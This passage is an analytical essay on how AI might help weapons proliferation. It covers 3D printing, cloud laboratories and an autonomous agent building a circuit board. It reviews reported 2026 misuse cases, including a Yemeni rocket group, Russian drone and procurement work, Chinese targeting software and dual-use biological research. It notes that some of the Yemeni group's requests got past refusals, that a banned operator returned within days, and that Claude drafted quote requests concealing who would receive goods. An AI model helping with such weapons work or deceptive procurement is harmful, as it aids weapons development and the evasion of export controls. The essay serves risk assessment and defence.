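Someone who doesn't want to send a design file to a manufacturer can buy a 3D printer. The Berlin workshop focused mainly on how 3D printing, also called additive manufacturing, could help a state or group seeking nuclear weapons, and its participants found the risks "mostly theoretical".

The participants accepted that one printer can make many different shapes, with less waste and without special tooling for each, which makes printing attractive for prototypes, short production runs and complicated parts. But they rejected the idea that anyone can print anything anywhere, because skilled people had to create the design, turn it into instructions for the printer and run the machine. One participant said that developing a new printed metal part could take years of research. It was also difficult to get the same machine to produce the same part consistently, and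 the part usually needed further work, such as heat treatment, milling and polishing. For most of the nuclear components they considered, printing did not compete with ordinary manufacturing on cost, speed, safety or performance. Missile technology was a partial exception because industry was already adopting printing there.

The Stanley Center summary rates the risk as low partly because there was little public data on whether countries used 3D printing in their nuclear production. A lack of public data is weak evidence of low risk, especially for programmes that governments keep secret. The participants also expected that manufacturers would still need skilled workers, with less demand for some traditional trades and more for computer-aided design. Models have since become much better at computer-aided design.

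Later specialists have paid more attention to AI and printers together. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) described a report by three of its researchers, Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, Robert Shaw and Miles Pomper, which raised the possibility that generative AI could make it simpler to build WMD components. Two years later, Bajema and Zarka also saw 3D printers as a link between AI and physical objects, but still called the overall change an evolution rather than a revolution. These are expert judgements, like those from 2018, and they differ from the earlier ones largely because software could do more by then. In *Current State and Benchmarking Generative Artificial intelligence for Additive Manufacturing*, Surovi, Witherell and colleagues (2024) found that models' performance still varied from one printing task to another.

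More direct evidence comes from electronics. In *JARVIS*, Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2026) connected Claude Opus 5.5 to a robot arm, a desktop circuit-board printer, a machine that places components, and test instruments. A person asked for a notch filter, a circuit that blocks a narrow band of frequencies. The agent decided the filter should remove the 60 Hz hum that mains electricity adds to a signal, set the numerical requirements, designed the circuit and wrote the programs for the machines. It then rehearsed the whole job in a simulation of the bench built from its own 3D scans. The rehearsal exposed five defects, including a test plan that would have rejected a good board.

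The person read the plan and typed one sentence of approval. The agent then built and tested the board in 42 steps over 2 hours 39 minutes. Nobody touched the equipment, although someone stood by the emergency stop. The arm also changed the printer's tools, which the manufacturer expects a person to do. When the printer failed to recognise a tool, the agent had the arm take it off and put it back. Heating and cooling took up 93 of the 159 minutes, so a more capable model wouldn't have finished much sooner.

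The board cut the hum by a factor of about 340, more than the required 100. It failed one of its four checks because it weakened very slow signals by about 14%, above the limit of roughly 7%. The agent attributed the failure to an interaction between the circuit and whatever was connected to its output, and designed a new board to correct it. Zhou and colleagues had simulated the new board but not yet built it.

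They describe the design as the work of a capable newcomer. It was a small job, with only 14 parts on the board, six of them just contact pads. A single run also gives little evidence of how often the agent would succeed. Blank boards, ink, solder paste and components were already on the bench, and the 2 hours 39 minutes doesn't include the time it took to get everything working. Even so, the agent did all three of the printing jobs that the Berlin participants thought needed skilled people. It also made some decisions that a manufacturer would normally make. The printer's software won't print on a board that isn't flat enough, and the agent chose for itself how much unevenness to allow at each stage.

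Printing silver ink on a flat board is far easier than making a metal part that has to survive heat and stress, so the experiment does not contradict what the Berlin participants said about metal.

### Ordering experiments from a cloud laboratory

A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that runs experiments ordered over the internet. Companies have long done contract research, but their customers give general directions, such as a request for a particular molecule. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) explains that a cloud laboratory's customers can specify the exact, low-level instructions. Language models are well suited to writing such instructions, but any mistakes by the customer or the model go straight into the experiment.

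Chemists were connecting language models to laboratory equipment by 2023. Coscientist used GPT-4 to search documents, write code and run automated instruments on six tasks. ChemCrow gave a model 18 chemistry tools and carried out selected syntheses within an expert-designed workflow. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review, concludes that such systems can automate parts of the cycle from design to testing but fall short of a general scientist working unattended. *GPT-Lab* (2023) reports that its model's answers were often inaccurate, so software had to check them and ask again, which raised the cost. Later systems took on more of the process. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) lists one from 2024 in which six specialised agents developed a reaction from start to finish.

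In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced a much larger experiment. It aimed to make a harmless fluorescent protein more cheaply in a mixture that contains the protein-making machinery of bacteria but no living cells. GPT-5 proposed recipes, robots in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston mixed and measured them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. After six rounds in six months, the best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 of the best earlier work, according to Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. They count 29,527 recipes on 480 plates over the six rounds, but their paper also gives totals of 36,000 recipes and over 580 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) uses the larger totals.

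People still did a lot of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote every protocol for the robots, made the bacterial extract, and prepared and loaded the ingredients. GPT-5 could vary the recipe only within a fixed format, and software rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out. Early on, GPT-5 detected that results from supposedly identical samples varied by more than 40%. Staff then reformulated some of the stock liquids, testing them by hand, and reduced the typical variation to 17%.

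The 40% drop in cost also doesn't measure the model's contribution alone. Each litre of the new mixture cost about 23% less than a litre of the old one and yielded 27% more protein. Staff had improved both the extract and the DNA shortly before the results jumped, and the better extract could account for part of the higher yield. At about the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper that described the earlier record. Smith and colleagues took the $698 for the old recipe from that paper's figures, so the comparison doesn't show how the old recipe would have done with the new extract. The $422 for the new recipe comes from small tubes that people tested by hand, after the robots had narrowed down the candidates. When the researchers used another of the best recipes to make 12 other proteins, only six appeared in clearly visible amounts.

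GPT-5's designs were nevertheless quite reliable. Only two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws. In one, the model had divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting units, and every sample contained only two sugars. The software check missed this error, and the researchers discovered it only after the robots had run the plate. But the error rate would have been higher without the check. Some designs failed the check, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed.

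Other developers are automating some of the jobs that people did for GPT-5. Setting up an experiment on a laboratory robot can take a scientist and an engineer weeks of discussion. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026) described AutoLabs, an agent that quickly turns a scientist's goals into instructions for the robot. Barchart's *Ginkgo Bioworks Launches Ginkgo Cloud Lab Powered by Autonomous Lab Infrastructure*, a company announcement, describes a service that offers over 70 instruments through a web browser. A customer submits a protocol in ordinary language, and an agent assesses whether the instruments can run it. Khalil, Elsawah and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-driven workflow for the accelerated optimization of cell-free protein synthesis*, used ChatGPT-4 to write all the code for the design stage of a similar project, and the code needed no manual correction.

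These tools mainly save planning and programming time. *Self-Building Labs*, by Zhou and colleagues, describes a more ambitious system in which an agent builds its own chemistry laboratory and checks its protocols in a simulation before running them. The 2025 review *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* gives autonomous cloud laboratories as its example of full automation, in which the machines clean and calibrate themselves. The laboratory that GPT-5 used was well short of full automation because it relied on people to fill it.

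### Why production is the least developed pathway

The circuit-board run and the protein experiment both began after people had solved most of the supply problems. In the protein experiment, GPT-5 suggested more than 20 extra ingredients, and staff bought the ones they could find on the market. They couldn't buy most of the enzymes it proposed, so the model had to work without them. Supplies are harder for a weapons maker to get, because governments control many of the relevant materials, including fissile material, which no parts service or desktop printer can supply.

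Making one working object is also easier than making many that work equally well. The protein results varied widely until people improved the liquids, and metal printers were also inconsistent in 2018. An agent can analyse measurements, but somebody has to provide the instruments and enough extra parts for testing, including tests that break them.

These experiments produced tiny quantities. Each protein sample was 20 microlitres, so even 580 completely full plates would have yielded less than five litres in six months. Larger batches can also behave differently. The $422 recipe produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the small wells, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture there. *AP‐Lab*, an AI-driven platform for pilot-scale production, treats the move to larger batches as a separate task, and skilled engineers suggested which conditions the platform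 should vary. The circuit-board bench would make about nine boards a day running nonstop. That could be enough for someone who needs a few mechanical or electronic parts, but not for someone who needs a chemical in bulk.

A service or cloud laboratory provides machines, materials and skilled staff, but strangers handle the order and may notice what it is for. Private machines avoid that risk, but their owner has to buy, stock and maintain them. Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) reports a US Department of Homeland Security warning that cloud laboratories could allow the stealthy development of weapons components, although access to laboratories was still a hurdle. A customer could hide the purpose of an experiment more easily than the experiment itself, because the laboratory receives the instructions and its staff load the ingredients. Whether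 the staff would recognise a dangerous order depends partly on how well the company screens its orders and customers.

The number of laboratories also matters, because a customer refused by one may try another. The title of a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, disputes one high estimate. But the number may well grow. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, cites a programme that the US National Science Foundation announced in 2025 to work towards a network of programmable cloud laboratories.

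## What have people trying to build weapons used these models for?

The best public evidence of whether people who want weapons turn to AI comes from AI companies, which can examine what their users ask. Laboratory trials and benchmarks measure only what a model can do, and governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have usually had to infer what weapons programmes were doing from recovered hardware and public sources. On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published case studies of people who had used its Claude models for weapons work, often while that work was still going on.

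### Six weapons cases

Anthropic's report describes six weapons cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of them, people used Claude to develop weapons systems or their software. In the other two, people used it to buy goods and to gather intelligence on a foreign weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) counts all six, while Zee News' *Inside the Anthropic report* counts only the four development cases and calls the one in Yemen "one of four". The report covers five biological cases separately.

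Anthropic picked the cases as its most notable and novel, so the total is no guide to how common such misuse is.

| Case | What users did with Claude | Pathway | How far the work got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen: rockets and missiles | Did research, wrote and simulated flight software, investigated a failed test | Knowledge retrieval, engineering design, troubleshooting | One known field test, which appears to have failed |
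| Russia: drone swarm | Wrote and tested the drones' software | Engineering design, up to the edge of production | Simulation, and code on real circuit boards |
| China: torpedo defence | Wrote a specification, a proposal and some control software | Engineering design, some knowledge retrieval | Documents and partial software |
| China: air-defence suppression | Built software for choosing targets | Engineering design, but for using weapons instead of making them | Twelve versions of the software |
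| Russia: procurement | Looked for suppliers, compared prices, drafted orders | Production (ordering only) | Requests for quotes, and an order described as shipped |
| China: directed-energy weapons | Combined public information on a foreign weapon | Knowledge retrieval | Briefings for officials |

### The cell in Yemen

A small group in northern Yemen had three programmes: a guided rocket, a ballistic missile and a family of missile variants. Its members used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software, in place of human software engineers. They ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic blocked many of their requests, but not all.

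The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the members asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that run offline without Claude.

The questions after the launch are troubleshooting in Stewart's sense, because the group had a real failure to explain. This may be the clearest public example of someone using a model to troubleshoot a weapon, but it's also the least detailed part of the story. Anthropic doesn't report whether Claude's diagnosis was right, or whether the group fired another rocket. A failed launch is also harder to diagnose than a flask of dead yeast, whose sugar the brewer can measure again the next day. The rocket may be in pieces, and testing each new explanation in flight requires another one.

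The failure also does not show that Claude wrote bad software. A rocket can fail because of its motor, a loose joint, a sensor or its code, and Anthropic had only a limited view of the overall programme. If the code was at fault, the group had probably run it successfully in simulations that did not match the conditions of a real launch.

Claude's help with software may stay useful to the group after the ban for longer than its help with the failed test, because working code can go into many later designs, while an explanation of one launch is useful mainly for the next attempt. It is unclear how much Claude contributed to the offline tools, since Anthropic says only that the group built them and that they don't depend on Claude.

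Anthropic doesn't name the group. SecurityWeek's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026), an Associated Press story, places the users in territory that the Iran-backed Houthi rebels control, and Zee News says the details point to the Houthis themselves. That inference is reasonable, because few other people there could test a guided rocket, but the users' location alone doesn't establish who they were. Their identity matters for judging uplift because the Houthis already had a large arsenal of missiles and drones. If the users were Houthis, Claude was helping an established missile programme.

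### The other weapons cases

In all four development cases, according to Anthropic, the users already had the hardware and the expertise. Claude mostly supplied software and documents.

A few freelancers, rather than a state body, probably ran the Russian drone project. They wanted to build a swarm of autonomous attack drones, and got as far as testing the software in simulation and loading some of it onto real boards. Anthropic tied nine accounts to the group, but eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work unrelated to weapons.

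Anthropic couldn't verify the freelancers' claim that they had funding from Russia's defence ministry and two other state-backed programmes. Such claims call for caution because people exaggerate to their sponsors, and the same exaggerations appear in the chats that AI companies read. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* describes a separate propaganda campaign, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, whose operators asked ChatGPT to help them find incidents they could falsely take credit for.

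One of the Chinese users built software for suppressing an opponent's air defences, and partway through the project changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic links this user to Chinese military research institutions. Writing the software was engineering, but its purpose was to plan the use of existing weapons, and Stewart's framework does not cover operational planning. The user also ran a second model on an internal network, out of Anthropic's reach.

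Another Chinese user spent much of the effort on paperwork, mainly a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. After each draft, the user had Claude attack it as a hostile expert, then used the criticism in the next version. Anthropic says this shortened the work but doesn't say by how much. A stronger proposal could help win approval and money, which a state programme needs as much as a design, but it doesn't make the system work better.

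The procurement case comes closest to the production pathway. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude and browser agents to search for suppliers, collect prices for about 40 items per tender, and draft requests for quotes. Of the work involved in ordering a part, agents seemed best suited to these office tasks, and here they did them for an organisation with real customers. The manager's briefings described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

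It was also the hardest case to recognise, because every request looked like ordinary business, and some of the work was. One of the five strands was a contract to build a hospital for a Russian National Guard unit, and for some of the orders Anthropic couldn't confirm that the customer had any link to the government or the defence industry. The agents saved a clerk a great deal of time, but there is no sign that they obtained anything a clerk with more time could not have ordered.

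In the last of the six cases, a three-person Chinese team used Claude to collect public information about foreign directed-energy weapons, which damage targets with beams of energy such as microwaves, and to work out who supplied their parts. Intelligence analysts did this sort of work long before chatbots, so the gain was probably in speed.

None of the six cases involves a beginner starting from nothing, which is consistent with the specialists who told Bajema and Zarka that people with expertise and resources posed the greatest risk. But Anthropic was looking for notable cases, and a novice who asks a few alarming questions and gets refusals would not count as one. The cases are therefore good evidence that skilled people find these models useful for weapons work, but very weak evidence about everyone else.

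### Biological research with two possible uses

All five biological cases involve working scientists. Anthropic withheld the names of their institutions and countries, and it does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

Three of the cases concern viruses. In the first, Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter a mosquito-borne virus. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. In the second, a researcher discussed bird flu experiments with two of Anthropic's weaker models over several weeks and thousands of messages. In the third, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application, from the hypothesis to the statistics, for work on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

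The remaining two cases concern toxins. One researcher catalogued venom molecules and built software to optimise them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and other medicines. Another redesigned toxins on a computer for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in the progress reports vague.

Each of these projects could lead to a medicine or a vaccine, but could also help someone who wanted a weapon. A finding about how a virus evades the immune system, for example, can help researchers weaken the virus or preserve its ability to evade. Anthropic therefore relied heavily on context, such as a military address or a request to be vague. These signs also have innocent explanations, since armies study diseases because soldiers catch them, and scientists often keep unpublished work quiet.

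According to The Next Web, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the *New York Times* that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the mosquito-borne virus into a weapon. But he said such research at a military institution was concerning.

Even a scientist's honest account of their work might not reveal whether it is meant for weapons. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science, because nobody had told them what the programme was for. In an organisation like that, the few people who intend to build weapons may never use a chatbot.

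The two toxin cases belong with engineering design, since the product was a molecule or a tool for designing molecules. The virus cases combine knowledge retrieval with planning, data analysis and a lot of writing. Anthropic describes its models' help in the bird flu case as limited and primarily clerical, but by its own account that help included designing the study and deciding which experiments mattered most, which most scientists would not consider clerical. Writing the grant application in an hour more clearly saved time, probably weeks, but the laboratory already had its staff and high-containment rooms.

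Anthropic also found about 35 separate research efforts in 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, and most were ordinary civilian science. It considers its five cases evidence that states of concern use Claude for research with a possible weapons application, but not a sign that a biological attack with Claude's help is imminent. Both conclusions seem about right, although the first depends on Anthropic's own judgement of which states and institutions are a concern.

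### The ChatGPT accounts

In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, according to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026). OpenAI suspended the users but did not tell the authorities. Specialists who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", and the instructions were simple enough for a high-school student.

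The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that OpenAI flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly also told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers.

This is knowledge retrieval, and it is evidence of what people asked and what they could get. It is unknown whether any of them could have used the answers. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons. Murdering one person with poison is terrible, but it isn't what people usually mean by proliferation. A few hundred people is also a tiny share of everyone who uses chatbots.

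Some of the users may not have wanted a weapon, since people do ask chatbots shocking things to see what happens. The Romanian article *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș* notes that the Journal could not establish whether the conversations were real attempts or tests of the chatbots' limits.

That uncertainty makes the decision not to call the police somewhat easier to understand. OpenAI says it refers cases to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible and real. But according to the Romanian article, one user received detailed explanations about a deadly toxin and then mentioned wanting to kill his or her parents. If that is accurate, the user stated an intention and identified the victims, which seems enough to make the threat credible. US federal law does not require AI companies to report such users.

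### Smaller and later cases

Chatbots can give violent people very ordinary help. Pearl recounts a *New York Times* report that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian extremist group, asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, practised a great deal, and then used them in a successful attack. Pearl objects that a good book on motocross would probably have helped as much. Stewart makes the same argument about public information, and it's fairly persuasive here because the group still needed the motorcycles and the practice. Still, if the report is accurate, this modest advice contributed to a successful attack, whereas the rocket test in Yemen apparently failed despite the help of far more sophisticated software.

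Police cases involving individuals have also begun to appear, with few details so far. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), describes the arrest of a Montreal teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager used AI in the suspected planning. The Conway Daily Sun's *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026), a syndicated story from November, covers a police raid on a "doomsday prepper" that forced the evacuation of 80 properties. Neither the police allegation in the first case nor the headline's question in the second establishes what a model contributed.

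### What company records can't show

Nearly everything known about the eleven Claude cases comes from Anthropic. In *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, Combs quotes an anonymous user of the social network X who complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified". An anonymous post carries little weight, but the complaint is fair because Anthropic published no full transcripts and, in the biological cases, also withheld the countries. It had good reasons, since the details might help an attacker or endanger a scientist, but outsiders have to take its word.

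Anthropic also has its own interest in publishing these cases, because evidence that it catches weapons makers reassures governments and evidence that foreign militaries want Claude helps advertise it. But Anthropic admits that some of the Yemeni group's requests got through, and that an operator it banned in one of the virus cases was back within days. It would probably have left those details out if it were writing purely to impress.

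The cases also include only people whom Anthropic caught. Six cases would mean about twelve projects in total if its investigators find half of them, and about three hundred if they find one in fifty. Nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows which is closer. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers don't appear in these cases.

The way cases are detected probably also affects which countries appear. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China or Russia, so users there break its rules by logging in, which gives investigators an extra reason to look at them. Anthropic banned both toxin researchers for breaking its regional rules, not for their biology. Investigators would not have that extra reason to look at a similar project in a country where Claude is freely available.

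The most serious gap is that none of these cases shows what would have happened without AI. Anthropic says the Yemeni group used Claude in place of software engineers, but it can't say whether the group would otherwise have hired engineers, taken a year longer or given up. The amount of uplift would be very different in each case. The laboratory trials did have a control group, but they tested volunteers on harmless tasks rather than real weapons makers.

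Banning the group in Yemen could in principle allow a rough comparison of its progress with and without Claude, because the group presumably carried on after the ban. If its progress slowed sharply, that would suggest Claude had mattered a good deal, provided the group hadn't switched to another model. But the ban also cut off Anthropic's view of the group, so the company can't see whether its progress slowed.

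## Which other pathways could emerge?

Some of the activity in Anthropic's September report doesn't fit neatly into the four kinds of help. The procurement manager in Moscow needed sellers who wouldn't learn where the goods were going. A Russian hacking group took drone software from the company that owned it. Stewart called for later work to look for pathways specific to each type of weapon, so he didn't regard his list as final. But the list would become too long to be useful if every new use of AI counted as a pathway.

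### A test for a new pathway

A new pathway should supply something a weapons programme needs that knowledge retrieval, troubleshooting, engineering design and production do not. Testers should also be able to assess it with a distinct kind of evidence, and regulators to control it in a distinct way, because otherwise labelling it separately would not change what either of them does.

Translation meets neither criterion. A model that translates a German machining handbook may be very useful to someone who reads only English, but it supplies information that already exists, and a tester would check it in much the same way as any other explanation. A forged certificate is different because it could provide access that knowledge alone does not. In a country that sells refrigerant gas only to certified technicians, an uncertified repairer who knows everything about air conditioning may still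 be unable to buy the gas.

| Candidate | What it would supply | How someone could test it | Who could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive procurement | A seller's or licensing office's consent | Mock orders to suppliers that have agreed to take part | Suppliers, banks and customs officers |
| Theft of protected designs | Information that its owner keeps secret | Attacks on simulated networks | The owner of the network |
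| Scientific discovery | A molecule or protein that nobody has described | Laboratory measurements of harmless examples | Whoever runs the specialised tool or holds its data |
| Programme coordination | Planning and management | Long, ordinary projects with and without a coordinating agent | A company that can see the whole project |
| Robotics | Skilled hands | Unfamiliar manual tasks in an unprepared room | Makers and sellers of robots |

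A candidate that meets both conditions is worth tracking separately, whether or not AI can do the job yet. For several of these candidates, there is little evidence that it can.

### Acquiring a weapon and using one

The experts surveyed by Bajema and Zarka put disinformation and operational planning among the nearest risks for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons alike. Both concern the use of a weapon more than its acquisition, so neither is a candidate for a new pathway to proliferation. Someone planning the time and place of an attack already has a weapon or assumes they will have one. Disinformation can spread panic after an attack and hinder the medical response, but it can also do harm without any weapon. Bajema and Zarka suggest that psychological operations and faked incidents could have more impact than real chemical attacks.

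This probably helps explain the experts' ranking. A false report of an outbreak requires only text, images and an audience, and generative AI is already good at producing text and images. Nobody has to obtain controlled material or keep anything stable in storage.

The boundary between acquisition and use is less clear for delivery, the last of the five stages of weapons development. Writing software that steers a missile counts as acquisition because the software is part of the weapon, while choosing the missile's target counts as use. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) similarly tests models separately as "targeters", who find people and places, and as weapons developers.

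A model can be better than another at locating photographs but worse at writing drone flight software. Claude Mythos Preview located 6,000 social media photographs with a median error of 37 km, compared with 181 km for Claude Opus 5. But when the models wrote flight software for a simulated drone, Opus 5's code hit the target in 20% of 540 launches and Mythos Preview's in 13%. A developer that tested only one of these abilities could therefore misjudge the other. The drone tests took place entirely in simulation, and Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now.

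*Mind the Gap* (2024) objects to drawing the boundary around weapons in this way. It argues that a fixation on hypothetical CBRN weapons has narrowed the measures people consider against proliferation, and that AI for military surveillance and targeting is itself spreading. The objection is a good one where the software is the military capability, because an army that downloads a targeting model gains a new capability without manufacturing anything. This is a reason to study the spread of military software as well, but planning an attack is still not a step towards building a weapon.

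AI can still affect acquisition by changing how much a group wants a weapon. A group may want a weapon more if AI makes it easier to use, or may lose interest in building one if a convincing hoax would serve the same purpose.

### Deceptive procurement

The production pathway covers finding a supplier and placing an order, on the assumption that the supplier is willing to sell. For many dual-use goods, the supplier or a government office first asks who the customer is and what the goods are for. Deceptive procurement means giving false answers to these questions so that the order is approved.

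Deceiving suppliers takes convincing letters and documents, but also a real company, a bank account and a delivery address. A language model can help mainly with the paperwork. In the Moscow case, Claude drafted requests for quotes that concealed who would receive the goods, and it helped find intermediaries in other countries. Anthropic doesn't report whether these messages deceived any supplier. Experts surveyed by Bajema and Zarka also expected generative AI to help people pose as legitimate companies, although they thought hallucinations and existing screening would limit the benefit.

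Whether a model deceives suppliers better than a practised human does is conjecture. It certainly makes each attempt easier, but this may not help much. Suppose the uncertified repairer tries to buy refrigerant with a poorly forged certificate. One wholesaler in ten accepts it, two in ten confiscate it, and the other seven refuse the sale. One visit gives a 10% chance of success, and three visits give about 22%. Even with unlimited visits, the chance never exceeds one in three, because on each visit the repairer is twice as likely to lose the certificate as to get the refrigerant.

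Using a model to write more letters to suppliers of dual-use goods only increases the number of attempts to buy them. It would be more serious if the model made the letters more convincing, because each attempt would then be more likely to succeed. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of that effect for dual-use goods.

Procurement nevertheless passes the test more clearly than the other candidates. It requires a seller's consent, which none of the four kinds of help can supply and which the seller can refuse however good the model is. Much of the evidence about procurement is in trade records that AI companies never see.

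### Theft of protected designs

Knowledge retrieval is limited to what somebody has made available. Theft could supply the rest, including the classified and proprietary material that is mostly missing from models' training data. AI could help a thief get into a network, recognise which files matter and understand them well enough to use them.

Anthropic describes one group that has already combined these tasks. The group's methods and targets are consistent with Russian state espionage. It automated much of its hacking with AI, and people stepped in mostly to adjust the workflows. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the complete software development kit (the code and tools for building on a product) for a drone vision system, then spent several days working out the system's structure, parts and suppliers.

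This is good evidence that AI-assisted hackers steal technology with military uses. It is weaker evidence of uplift, since state hackers stole designs long before they had language models, and Anthropic doesn't say that anyone has built a drone from the stolen material.

Tests suggest that AI models' general capability is growing. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed both of the institute's simulated attacks on small, undefended networks. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, had solved a better-protected network in every completed run. However, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that this network had no human defenders and that a router fault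 gave the models a better start than AISI intended.

The use of AI to steal a nuclear weapon design remains conjecture. Governments guard these designs much more closely than a drone company guards its software. But Bajema and Zarka warn that the designs will become more exposed if nuclear states connect more AI to their weapons systems and store more of the relevant information digitally.

Stolen designs can also be incomplete, as Pakistan found with the centrifuge plans that A.Q. Khan took. A modern thief might do better by taking test records as well as drawings. Someone who steals ten years of a brewery's fermentation logs along with its recipe learns what to aim for, what went wrong and how the brewers fixed it. An engineer could use such records to correct a simulation or fine-tune a model, so theft could make the engineering design pathway more useful to a newcomer.

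Theft therefore meets both conditions. It supplies information that a model can't retrieve, and the main defence against it is up to the network's owner, who may have no connection to the AI company.

### Discovery of new molecules and proteins

Chemists and biologists use specialised tools trained on molecular structures, protein sequences and laboratory measurements. Some predict a property, such as whether a compound is toxic. Others propose new structures that should have a property the user wants. Someone then has to make the molecule and test whether the prediction was right.

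The Strategist's *Counterproliferation in the age of AI* describes how researchers using generative AI to look for medicines found that it could also design a range of nerve agents, including VX. Since VX is a known Cold War weapon, this shows that the software could design a real poison, but not that it could find a new one that worked.

In one of Anthropic's toxin cases, the collection of venom molecules included both possible painkillers and molecules that act on targets linked to paralysis. A user could direct a tool that searches such a collection to look for either kind. Anthropic doesn't report whether anybody made or tested the resulting molecules.

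The experts Bajema and Zarka consulted thought AI was improving known classes of chemical agent more than creating fundamentally new ones, and saw the most scope in toxins. They also questioned whether many weapons makers want novelty. Existing agents work, and most violent groups, like many states, prefer methods they know. A state hoping to defeat an opponent's detectors or medical treatments would have a stronger reason to look for something new.

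Discovery requires laboratory evidence, because only experiments can show whether a predicted property is real. It may also require its own controls. Anthropic's biological classifier let most of the toxin work through, and the company says it intended this, since the classifier is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users.

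But discovery fails the first condition because it supplies a design, though the effects of that design are much harder to calculate than the sag of a shelf bracket. Discovery is best treated as a branch of engineering design with separate tests and controls.

### Robots in place of skilled hands

People who lack a manual skill can practise it, hire someone who has it, or use equipment that someone else has set up, including in cloud laboratories. A robot with enough dexterity would be another option.

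A robot would have to cope with surroundings that nobody had prepared for it. The robotic arm that built the circuit board worked at a bench where people had already set out the tools and stocked the materials. A home brewer's kitchen might have a sticky tap, an unlabelled jar and a flask slightly too wide for the gripper. Any of these could stop a machine that expects everything in a fixed place, although a person would handle them without thinking.

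Bajema and Zarka think that AI could take on more hands-on work as developers combine it with robots, perhaps including humanoid ones, but this is untested expert opinion. The experts they surveyed were cautious about today's robots and 3D printers. They expected these tools to give incremental advantages in making the non-nuclear parts of a nuclear weapon, but doubted their usefulness for the most specialised items, such as the plutonium core. Automated chemistry lagged behind automated biology because of its complicated reaction conditions and safety requirements. The biologists also pointed out that automation requires new skills, since somebody has to set up the machines and notice when they drift.

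Robots that need this much preparation are part of the production pathway. A general-purpose robot that could do delicate, unfamiliar work in an ordinary room would meet the first condition, because it would supply manual skill to someone without training or staff. It would also meet the second, because researchers could repeat the harmless laboratory tasks from the Active Site trial, give some novices a robot as well as a model, and see whether many more than 5% completed all the core tasks. The makers of such robots would also face decisions about their customers and software that don't arise for a chatbot.

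No such robot appears in the evidence so far. If one became cheap and widely available, it would probably matter more than any other candidate, because novices' lack of practical skill currently limits how much they gain from every other kind of help.

### Are agents a pathway, or a link between pathways?

An agent could in principle look for suppliers, write the simulation code and tell a robot what to do next. Arguably, this is a link between pathways, because none of the individual jobs is new. When an agent revises a bracket and orders it, it does engineering design and then production, and a tester can measure each with existing methods. Even the team of Claude instances in Yemen did familiar kinds of work, in roles that people had assigned. On this view, autonomy provides the same kinds of help faster and with less work for the user.

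Help with management could be a separate pathway. Ouagrham-Gormley found that biological weapons programmes depended on good management as well as on experts and information, and none of the four kinds of help supplies management. The bracket and wall plate didn't fit together because of a small failure of coordination, which an agent that kept track of the whole job could have prevented.

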